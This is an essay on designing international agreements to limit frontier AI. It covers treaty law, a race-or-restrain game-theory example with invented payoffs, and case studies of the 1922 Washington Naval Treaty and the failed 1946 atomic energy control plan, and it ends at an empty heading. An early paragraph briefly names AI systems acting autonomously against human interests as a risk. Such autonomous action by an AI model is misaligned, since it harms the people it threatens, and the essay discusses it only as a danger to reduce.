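# What makes international agreements on advanced AI risk workable

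## Why governments find it hard to agree on a new danger

Over the past century, governments have promised one another to limit or give up battleships, nuclear tests, germ weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have also failed to agree, as they did in 1946 over international control of atomic energy. Since 2023, diplomats have discussed the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and researchers have drafted agreements that would limit its development.

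People disagree about what such an agreement would be for. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists several risks that governments might want to reduce: AI systems that act on their own against human interests, even to the point of human extinction; military AI that upsets deterrence between nuclear powers; misuse, such as engineering a pandemic; and unemployment. A government that fears job losses and one that fears extinction could sign the same text and still disagree years later about whether the danger had passed.

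### From negotiation to binding law

Negotiators first settle a treaty's text and then adopt it. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the treaty's form and content. States then sign, but in most major treaties a signature does not yet bind them. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, signing authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty process. Signing does create one interim duty, which is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

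A state normally expresses its consent to a treaty by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Approval at home can be the hardest part of making a treaty. In the United States, the president negotiates treaties but can ratify one only if two-thirds of the Senate consents, so thirty-four senators can block it when all hundred vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains that the Senate may also attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying. Foreign governments therefore negotiate with a president who cannot guarantee that the United States will ratify the terms they agree on.

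Even a state that has ratified a treaty may have to wait for it to take effect. Treaties with many members usually set an entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of states that must ratify before the agreement binds anyone. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* reserves the term "contracting state" for a state that has given its consent, whether or not the treaty is in force. Once the treaty is in force, the states it binds are its parties. A low threshold lets a treaty start early with few members, while a high one keeps states from being bound by obligations that their rivals have escaped but lets a few holdouts block everybody.

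The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 also governs withdrawal. As Finke sets out, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a party has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen change of circumstances justifies withdrawal only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations.

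These defaults are strict, and many drafters write in exit options. An agreement may expire on a set date, allow a review to end it, or let a party withdraw after a notice period, which is the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the obligations. Some arms treaties add an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a party leave if events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized that party's supreme interests.

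### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) write in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that the parties have a legal duty to keep the terms, that a state that breaks them is responsible for the breach, and that the injured side may seek reparations or take countermeasures.

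A political commitment, a public promise between governments that is not legally binding, has none of these consequences. Breaking one can still hurt a government. International law itself relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation, as Bradley and colleagues point out, so binding and nonbinding agreements often work in much the same way. A political commitment can also contain precise terms and even means of enforcing them. The Congressional Research Service cites the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made promises about borders, human rights and economic cooperation, as an example of a nonbinding text with moral and political weight.

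Political commitments appeal to governments largely because they are quick to make. An American president can make one without a vote in Congress. In 2015 a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, and he answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". That was an exaggeration, but treaties had become less common. According to Bradley and colleagues, the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 a year and the Obama administration about five. Political commitments also carry the risk that the parties will disagree about whether they are bound. Washington regarded the Iran agreement as nonbinding, while Tehran insisted that it was binding.

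### Why the first response is usually weak

Governments tend to respond to a new technology first with declarations, recommendations and technical guidelines, and with binding rules only much later. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, attributes this pattern to two pressures that peak at different times.

When a technology is new, nobody knows exactly what it will do, and a few states hold most of the capacity to use it. Those states see mainly benefits while the others see mainly risks, so they want different rules. For example, states with strong cyberwarfare forces are less willing to accept controls on them. Governments with weak agricultural biotechnology industries favour precautionary rules on genetically modified crops, while those with strong industries want rules that don't restrict their exports.

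Both obstacles shrink as knowledge and capacity spread. By then, however, companies, agencies and earlier soft rules have grown up around the technology, and changing course has become expensive. Rabitz calls this lock-in. The combination resembles what the scholar Collingridge called the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to steer early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify doing so, but control is slow and costly once the harms are clear.

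Rabitz uses nuclear power as an example of the late stage. The IAEA's safety standards of 1978 were nonbinding. Within a year of the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, governments adopted one agreement on early notification of accidents and another on assistance. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Rabitz argues that these agreements mostly made existing rules binding. Rabitz's example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the deliberate redesign of living things, for which international bodies have so far produced little beyond nonbinding guidance.

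The two cases were picked as typical, so they illustrate the theory but do not test it, and the claim that stronger rules would have done more good in each is counterfactual. Rabitz also acknowledges an older view that concentrated power helps cooperation, because a few strong states can set up rules and maintain them for everyone else. Whether concentrated power helps or hinders cooperation probably depends on whether the strong states themselves feel threatened.

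### Restrain or race: a worked example

Suppose two equal states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers here are invented. L is the loss each state believes a disaster would bring, measured in the same units as the gains.

If both governments hold back, each gains 3. If one races alone, it gains 5 for coming first and the other gains nothing, but both face a 10 percent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.1L for each. If both race, neither pulls far ahead, so each gains only 1, and the chance of disaster rises to 12 percent.

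| Payoff to one state | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 3 | 5 − 0.1L | 0 − 0.1L | 1 − 0.12L |
| L = 10 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.2 |
| L = 30 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2.6 |
| L = 60 | 3 | −1 | −6 | −6.2 |

In the first case, L = 10. If the other state restrains, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the other state races, it gets −0.2 by racing and −1 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so both states race and each gets −0.2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it even if the other kept it.

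As L grows, the payoff from racing alone falls, and at L = 20 it equals the payoff from mutual restraint. Above that point, a state that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. At L = 30, for example, it gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing.

Yet at L = 30 racing is still the best reply to racing, with a payoff of −2.6, against −3 for restraint. The rival's race has already created most of the danger. Joining in adds two percentage points of risk, which lowers a state's payoff by 0.6, but it also brings a gain of 1. So the game has two stable outcomes, one where both states restrain themselves and one where both race. In each, neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side would restrain itself if it were sure the other would, but not otherwise.

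With L = 22, restraint is the better bet only for a state that thinks the other is more than about 74 percent likely to show restraint. This threshold falls to 50 percent with L = 25 and about 29 percent with L = 30, so greater fear of the disaster makes up for some lack of trust. Restraint becomes the best choice whatever the other side does only when L is above 50, and that figure depends entirely on the invented two points of extra risk.

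Both states also have to share the belief. If one thinks L is 30 and the other still thinks it is 10, the unworried state will race whatever the other does, and the worried one, knowing this, will race too.

A threat is legible when officials can observe it, measure it and trace it to a cause well enough to act on it. Making a grave danger legible raises officials' estimate of L, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. Even then, two frightened states may still race under a wide range of beliefs.

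In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a fuller argument of this type about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, using payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk of war. They lower racing alone to 3, because a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. Raising mutual restraint to 5 for the benefits of cooperation produces an assurance problem. They caution that only the order of the numbers matters.

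Their argument depends heavily on its last step, since without it racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3, and they leave open how likely governments are to achieve the cooperation that earns the 5. They also decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, arguing that no such certainty exists and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to do so. That seems right as far as it goes, but it will not do much to reassure a government that already believes its rival is racing.

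### Danger, actors and exits

The example leaves out many problems that real governments face, and three questions about any proposed agreement cover most of them.

Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated about them, so the danger was already visible to governments. A history of early nuclear policy, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, contrasts this with AI, whose accident risks are subtler and depend more on theory. AI is also dual-use, with both harmless and dangerous applications, so possessing it does not by itself show intent.

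Governments must settle which actors need to take part in an agreement, and how many. A relevant actor is a state, company or other body whose refusal to take part could defeat the agreement's purpose. Scharre argues in *Army of None* (2018) that arms control was easier in the Cold War, when there were only two great powers. With more states, governments must also consider how many will join, a problem the ozone agreement of 1987 illustrates most clearly. Companies make it harder still to settle who must take part, because private firms do most of the work on AI, whereas states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades.

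Finke expects states to insist on a plausible way out of an AI agreement, because their view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields, and because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. But as the game shows, an easy exit also weakens each side's confidence that the other will keep restraining itself. Governments also need to defend an agreement at home. A face-saving term, which can be a provision, wording or side deal, helps by letting a government make a concession without appearing to have yielded.

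Verification lets the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping its terms. The measurements that expose cheating can also make the danger easier to see. Reliable checks can persuade a relevant actor to join when it would not take its rivals' word, and can show whether a non-party is catching up. They also make withdrawals less frightening, since a notice period protects the remaining parties only if they can find out what the departing state is building.

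In the worked example, verification raises each state's confidence in the other. Enforcement instead changes the payoffs, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. At L = 10, a penalty of more than 1 on whoever races alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, but somebody would have to be able to impose it.

Inspections can reveal military or commercial secrets, but some bans have held without them, according to Scharre, who thinks the fear of retaliation in kind is the main restraint on states. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan used poison gas only on people who could not retaliate with it. Checking compliance with limits on AI raises its own technical problems, though the large computing centres that frontier systems now need are hard to hide.

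### Who builds frontier AI

Only a few companies build frontier AI, and nearly all of them are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or Chinese (Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai). All of them need compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and its supply chain is narrow. The analyst Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that US firms make almost all of the sophisticated chips that the largest models run on. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, report that US-led restrictions deny China some of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. The difference in resources is large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax combined. The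 American lead in models is much smaller. McGuire estimated it at six to eight months in July 2026, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, when the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In October 2026 the state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but that figure does not convert into months. Moonshot also lets anyone download its leading model, Kimi K3, so an agreement among the makers would not reach every user.

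### Choosing the cases

Agreements of the past century differ in how easily the thing they controlled could be recognised, how many countries had to take part, and how they could end. Any navy could recognise a battleship, but a laboratory growing germs for a weapon may look much like one making vaccines. Five naval powers could settle the Washington treaty of 1922 among themselves, but protecting the ozone layer needed nearly every country that made the chemicals damaging it or might later make them. Some agreements ran for a fixed term, others let a party leave on a few months' notice, and the nuclear agreements that have collapsed did so in different ways.

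The comparison should include failed attempts, because studying only the successes is misleading. If every agreement that lasted had provided for inspections, inspections would look like the cause, even if the failed plans had included them too. With only a handful of cases, it is still hard to isolate the effect of any one feature, because the agreements differ in many ways at once and no one can rerun a negotiation with one feature changed. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from statistical studies of many treaties and experiments with negotiating groups.

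## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to stop building battleships and to scrap some if the other naval powers did the same. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their battle fleets. It took effect in August 1923 and ran until the end of 1936.

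### Costs and ships that governments could count

Three of the five powers, the United States, Britain and Japan, were racing to build warships. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes Japan's "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, and the United States' decision to have a "Navy Second to None". American yards were building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, which carried battleship guns but were faster and had thinner armour. Britain had work under way on four large ships, and Japan had just launched the Mutsu, the largest battleship in the world, according to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994).

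The expense alarmed all three governments. When the American battleship West Virginia was launched a week into the conference, it had cost 15 million dollars and needed another 10 million, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *The Naval Ratio* (1921). At that price, the thirteen American ships under construction would have cost 325 million dollars. Four years of war had weakened Britain's economy, and the country faced severe labour unrest. Limits might save Japan from ruin, or from a premature war fought to justify the spending, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922).

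According to its preamble, the treaty was meant to contribute to peace and reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". Its negotiators were not responding to a foreseen catastrophe. The problem was easy to see because the costs appeared in every naval budget and rivals could count one another's ships. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard and had no peaceful use. Hughes could therefore propose a single measure of naval strength, the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). In a telegram printed in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he remarked that nobody seemed to contest this measure.

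The treaty needed only five signatories because few other countries could build such ships, and Germany and Russia were no longer first-rank powers. The parties also agreed not to build oversized warships for non-signatories or to sell or give their own warships to foreign navies.

### The terms

The figures below come from the official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

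| | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Share of US limit | Capital ships kept at first | Finished ships to scrap at once | Unfinished ships to scrap | Aircraft-carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 18 | 15 | 13 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 22 | 20 | 4 (some only planned) | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 10 | 10 | 6 (and 8 planned ships cancelled) | 81,000 |
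| France | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

The total tonnage limits for the United States, Britain and Japan give the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is known. No new capital ship could displace (that is, weigh) more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches. The totals allowed for fifteen ships of that maximum weight each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

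These totals governed replacements, so the fleets did not match the ratio at first. Britain kept 580,450 tons, much of it in smaller ships, while the United States kept 500,650. Under the replacement schedule, the three largest navies would not have reached fifteen, fifteen and nine new or fairly new ships until 1942, six years after the treaty could first expire.

The building holiday barred the parties from starting replacement capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with some exceptions. The United States could finish two ships, Britain could build two, and France and Italy, which had older fleets, could each start new ships in 1927 and 1929. After the holiday, a new ship could normally enter service only when the one it replaced was twenty years old.

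Within six months of the treaty taking effect, governments had to make the first group of condemned ships unfit to fight by removing their guns, ammunition and other essential equipment. Within eighteen months they had to sink them, break them up or, in a few cases, convert them into targets. The treaty provided no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement ship, and give its displacement and main dimensions. Outsiders could count ships more easily than they could check a declared weight. Finke writes that several parties violated the treaty, some of them only in spirit.

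### Sixty percent and the Mutsu

Hughes based each country's allowance on the fleet it already had. The American plan gave Japan 60 percent of American strength, while Japan's naval experts wanted 70. Under the final limits, the difference would have been 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest permitted battleships. Hughes told Tokyo that 60 was generous because Japan's existing strength, counting work done on unfinished ships, was closer to 50 percent. He argued that a higher figure based on national needs would restart the race. This was a good negotiating position because experts could calculate existing strength, while any navy could claim to need more ships.

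The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, led the Japanese delegation. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Kato saw that mutual limits could favour Japan, because they would also shrink the American fleet. But the limits were difficult to defend in Japan. The minutes of a meeting in early December 1921, quoted by Pell in *Memorandum of Conversation*, record that Kato still believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue the technical case, and instead asked for suggestions on how to justify 60 percent to the Japanese people. The American plan would also have scrapped the Mutsu, which had entered service two days earlier.

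Kato said that news of American fortifications on Pacific islands alarmed the Japanese public, and he suggested that the United States agree not to strengthen its defenses in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would make the same promise for Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands.

Hughes first proposed a looser arrangement under which either country could fortify its islands after notifying the other, and the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own possessions. The United States eventually accepted a mutual freeze on fortifications, but only if Japan accepted the naval limits and joined the Four-Power Treaty. In that treaty, Japan, the United States, Britain and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to confer over disputes. The treaty also ended Britain's alliance with Japan.

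The freeze barred new bases and fortifications, and any expansion of warship repair facilities, in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Japan's outlying islands and some other places. It did not cover Hawaii or Singapore, which lies west of the treaty's line for British possessions. An American fleet sent against Japan would therefore have had no strong base west of Hawaii, while the smaller Japanese fleet could fight close to its own dockyards. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its lower ratio.

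The freeze served as a face-saving term, but it also had real military value, which probably made it easier to defend in Tokyo. Washington may have given up rather little by agreeing to it. At a 1936 meeting recorded by Pell, Admiral Standley pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and General Embick reported that the army considered them indefensible. They were speaking with hindsight, though, and the freeze itself had ruled out new fortifications for much of that time.

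*The Naval Ratio*, a press report of 14 December in Papers Past, announced that Japan had accepted the ratio and that the Americans had agreed to let it keep the Mutsu. In return, the United States could finish two battleships of the West Virginia class and Britain could build two new ones. This concession to Japanese opinion thus added four large ships to the American and British fleets, although the two countries had to scrap six older ones when the new ships were ready.

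The government in Tokyo took the decision on the ratio away from the naval experts. The American ambassador, Warren, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister, Uchida, presented the ratio to the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, as one part of a general Pacific settlement. Uchida argued that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. He did not mention 60 or 70 percent, but the council's members understood that Japan would not insist on 70 and raised no objection.

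The United States was also secretly reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams through the Cipher Bureau, a small codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley. According to the US Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the countries taking part over several months. Nedved (2023) writes in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* that Washington learned from this work that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were seeking. The National Security Agency's history *The Black Chamber* (2021) rates the decrypts as of "mixed importance", because some came late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but concludes that they helped the Americans get Japan to accept its minimum.

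The decrypts may help explain why Japan ended up at 60 percent rather than somewhere between 60 and 70, but Tokyo's willingness to go that low had more to do with money and the fear of isolation. Yardley published the story in 1931 in a book that sold well abroad, which probably did not help the treaty's defenders in Japan.

France disliked its rank too. In the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), the French ambassador relays a fear that the other powers would settle a principle that would later count against France. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

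### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had originally also proposed proportionate limits on smaller warships, to be worked out once the powers had agreed on battleships, but the treaty did not include them. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it could afford. Submarines and destroyers had no total limit either.

According to an account from Aberystwyth University, Japanese admirals saw cruisers with 8-inch guns as "semi-capital" ships that could help offset the hated 60 percent ratio, and they considered a 70 percent ratio in this class essential. The political scientist Hedley Bull, whose work Ernest May discusses in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, argued that the limits on big-gun ships had also stimulated work on submarines and aircraft carriers. Carriers are a less clear example of competition shifting to ships the treaty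 did not limit, because the treaty capped their total tonnage. It also let each party convert two capital ships due to be scrapped into carriers.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers. May thinks progress was slow after 1922 partly because professional officers had more influence in the later talks. Hughes's offer had surprised the admirals, and it became popular so quickly that they could not resist it.

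The powers tried again in London, where they signed a new treaty in April 1930. It extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines (the text is reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The United States was allowed 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, the class with larger guns, and Japan 108,400, again about 60 percent of the American total. But the United States agreed to delay the last three of its eighteen heavy cruisers, so Japan would have about 72 percent of the American tonnage in service until 1936, and each government could cite the ratio it preferred.

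France and Italy did not accept the London totals. The other three powers protected themselves with a clause that let any of them exceed its limits if new shipbuilding by a country outside the group threatened its security. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

### Two years' notice

The London compromise did not satisfy the Japanese navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces growing opposition among officers, particularly on the Naval General Staff, to the Navy Ministry's policy of accepting limits. The dispute ended in what Asada calls a violent collision over the London treaty. According to *Return to great power competition*, the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the start of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. In early 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota, told parliament he doubted that limiting navies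 by ratios was rational, according to *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*.

Any party could end the Washington treaty without giving a reason, but only with two years' notice and not before 31 December 1936. Later treaties with extraordinary-events clauses require a reason for withdrawal. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, so none would remain bound while a rival built freely. Short of ending the treaty, a government whose security had changed could call a conference to reconsider the terms, and a party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended.

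Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty at the earliest possible date. Time magazine wrote that the whole world had long expected this. The notice required the parties to meet within a year, but Japan demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain and walked out of the conference.

In 1936 Britain proposed renewing only the treaty's freeze on fortifications. American officials decided against this at the meeting that Pell recorded. The diplomat Norman Davis called the freeze one link in a chain that Japan had already broken in several places. Another official, Dooman, objected that the United States had granted the freeze as a concession and would now get nothing in return. The freeze lapsed with the rest of the treaty.

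Two weeks before the treaty expired, Japan's navy minister told party representatives that the new building programme did not aim for parity in numbers, according to press reports summarised in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936). This suggests Tokyo cared about formal equality at least partly for its own sake, though a minister defending a budget also had reason to make the programme sound modest.

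### Did the treaty fail?

Finke counts the treaty as a relative success, and Goldstein and Maurer credit the conference with averting a race in enormous battleships. The case that the treaty failed is that Japan was taking over Manchuria less than ten years after the conference, and the naval limits were breaking down by the mid-1930s. Goldstein and Maurer add that Britain and the United States did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s because of the limits.

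The record on battleships supports the favourable view. Neither the United States nor Japan began a new one between the signing and the end of 1936, and Britain began only the two that the treaty allowed. Some of this restraint might have come without the treaty, since the costs that led governments to negotiate would also have slowed construction. But the United States already had thirteen capital ships under construction and Japan had six, and without an agreement each would have found it hard to stop while the other kept building. The treaty therefore probably prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, although part of the competition moved to cruisers.

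The charge about rearmament is harder to judge. The treaty restricted American and British battleships until the end of 1936, but Japan's notice of withdrawal gave both governments two years to prepare. The Depression and public opposition to military spending would have limited their rearmament even without a treaty.

A more serious weakness was that the naval terms depended on a political settlement in Asia. Davis complained in 1936 that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, and had got extreme instability instead. The naval terms offered no remedy, because Japan could seize Manchuria without exceeding the treaty's ship limits.

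## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The talks failed even though the bomb's destructive power was well known and very few states mattered to the outcome. Only the United States had the weapon, which it had built with British and Canadian help, and the only rival it seriously feared was the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the Commission's work that November.

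### Ownership instead of inspection

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee took advice from five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians call their plan the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

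In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious solution, a ban on atomic weapons checked by inspectors. Making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs involve much the same steps, so a government could build most of a weapons industry without breaking the ban. They cited an estimate that guarding a single plant of one type would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research would not know to look for a factory based on a principle they did not know.

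The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own research. Countries could still carry out safer work under licence. This would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. The plan was conceivable only because every known way to make a bomb started with uranium.

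### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the idea of an Authority that would own or manage dangerous activities and inspect the rest, but it left more of the mining and refining to private industry (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

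Baruch's main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences that ranged from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority. Under the UN Charter, the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto any such punishment, so Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving no time for debate.

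Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both opposed sanctions, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). The United States had insisted on the veto in the UN Security Council a year earlier, because it would not let other countries order American forces into a war. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Council voted. Removing the veto would therefore have added little to American security. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the UN, and the veto was its main protection there.

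### The Soviet reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch's speech five days later, on 19 June. He proposed a convention under which governments would stop making atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* adds that they would also pass laws within six months to punish violators. A committee would work out how to check compliance. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but Moscow would have kept its veto there.

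The Soviet position on inspection shifted in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested calling for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed on 9 November. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspections of declared sites but not permanent inspectors, and they offered almost nothing on hidden sites.

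At the end of December the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had already declined to discuss the draft. According to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again asked for an early convention banning the weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to form part of one treaty covering the whole system of control. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947.

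### Who would have to move first

The consultants had not wanted to write about the transition to international control. According to Wu, they thought it was bad tactics to build distrust of other nations into the plan, but Acheson's committee insisted that they cover the transition. The committee's covering letter suggested bringing raw materials under control first, then industrial plants, and finally the bombs. The table compares this order with Gromyko's.

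| Step | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | Position if the process stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American order** | | | |
| Negotiations | Some secret theory | Little | A Soviet bomb might come up to a year sooner |
| Control of uranium and thorium | Control of its ore supplies | Secrecy about its deposits, and control of them | The United States still has its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet ore is |
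| Transfer of plants | Sole control of its plants, and industrial know-how | The right to build its own plants | Existing plants are still on American soil, but Moscow could seize any the Authority has built in the Soviet Union |
| End of the bombs | Its stockpile and the secrets of bomb design | Any legal route to a bomb | The United States relies on the Authority to warn it of cheating |
| **Soviet order** | | | |
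| Ban and destruction | Its stockpile and the right to replace it | The right to build a bomb | The United States has no bombs and cannot check for secret Soviet work |
| Agreement on control | Secrecy, to whatever extent the parties agree | Secrecy, to whatever extent the parties agree | The parties have the control system they managed to negotiate |

The order of steps in the American plan exposed the Soviet Union early. Wallace complained that Moscow had only "two cards", American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Once a government has revealed the location of a mine, it cannot make it secret again. Inspectors' findings could also have guided an attack, and several American generals favoured a preventive war during the years of the American nuclear monopoly. Barnard and colleagues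 assured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition, and Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion.

Moscow also could not know when the United States would give up its bombs. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making them and dispose of its stockpile once an adequate system of control was working effectively, but he gave no date. Under his proposals of 5 December, which Gromyko (1946) cabled to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, the Commission would decide when each stage was complete. Ten of its twelve members sided with the United States at the end of that month. Such a majority could have kept the Soviet Union under inspection for years while the United States kept its bombs.

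The Soviet order, with disarmament before inspection, exposed the United States instead. Washington had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet forces. In July Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. If the United States had disarmed and the talks on inspection had then collapsed, it would still have had its trained scientists and probably its bomb material, since even the Soviet negotiators did not want that destroyed. It could have rebuilt its weapons before the Soviet Union made its first ones, but only if it learned of Soviet cheating in time, and it would have had no inspectors to detect it.

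When the three largest navies met in Washington in 1922, they all had battleships to scrap, so they could scrap them over the same months. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union could offer only its secrecy and its freedom to build a bomb later, and nobody could say how many bombs those were worth. Smaller steps might have helped, such as a halt to American bomb production while the Authority surveyed the world's uranium. But Acheson's committee left the date for ending production open, and a halt would not have removed the bombs already in stock. The United States would not give those up until inspections had been shown to work, and the Soviet Union would not agree to wait that long.

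### Three explanations for the failure

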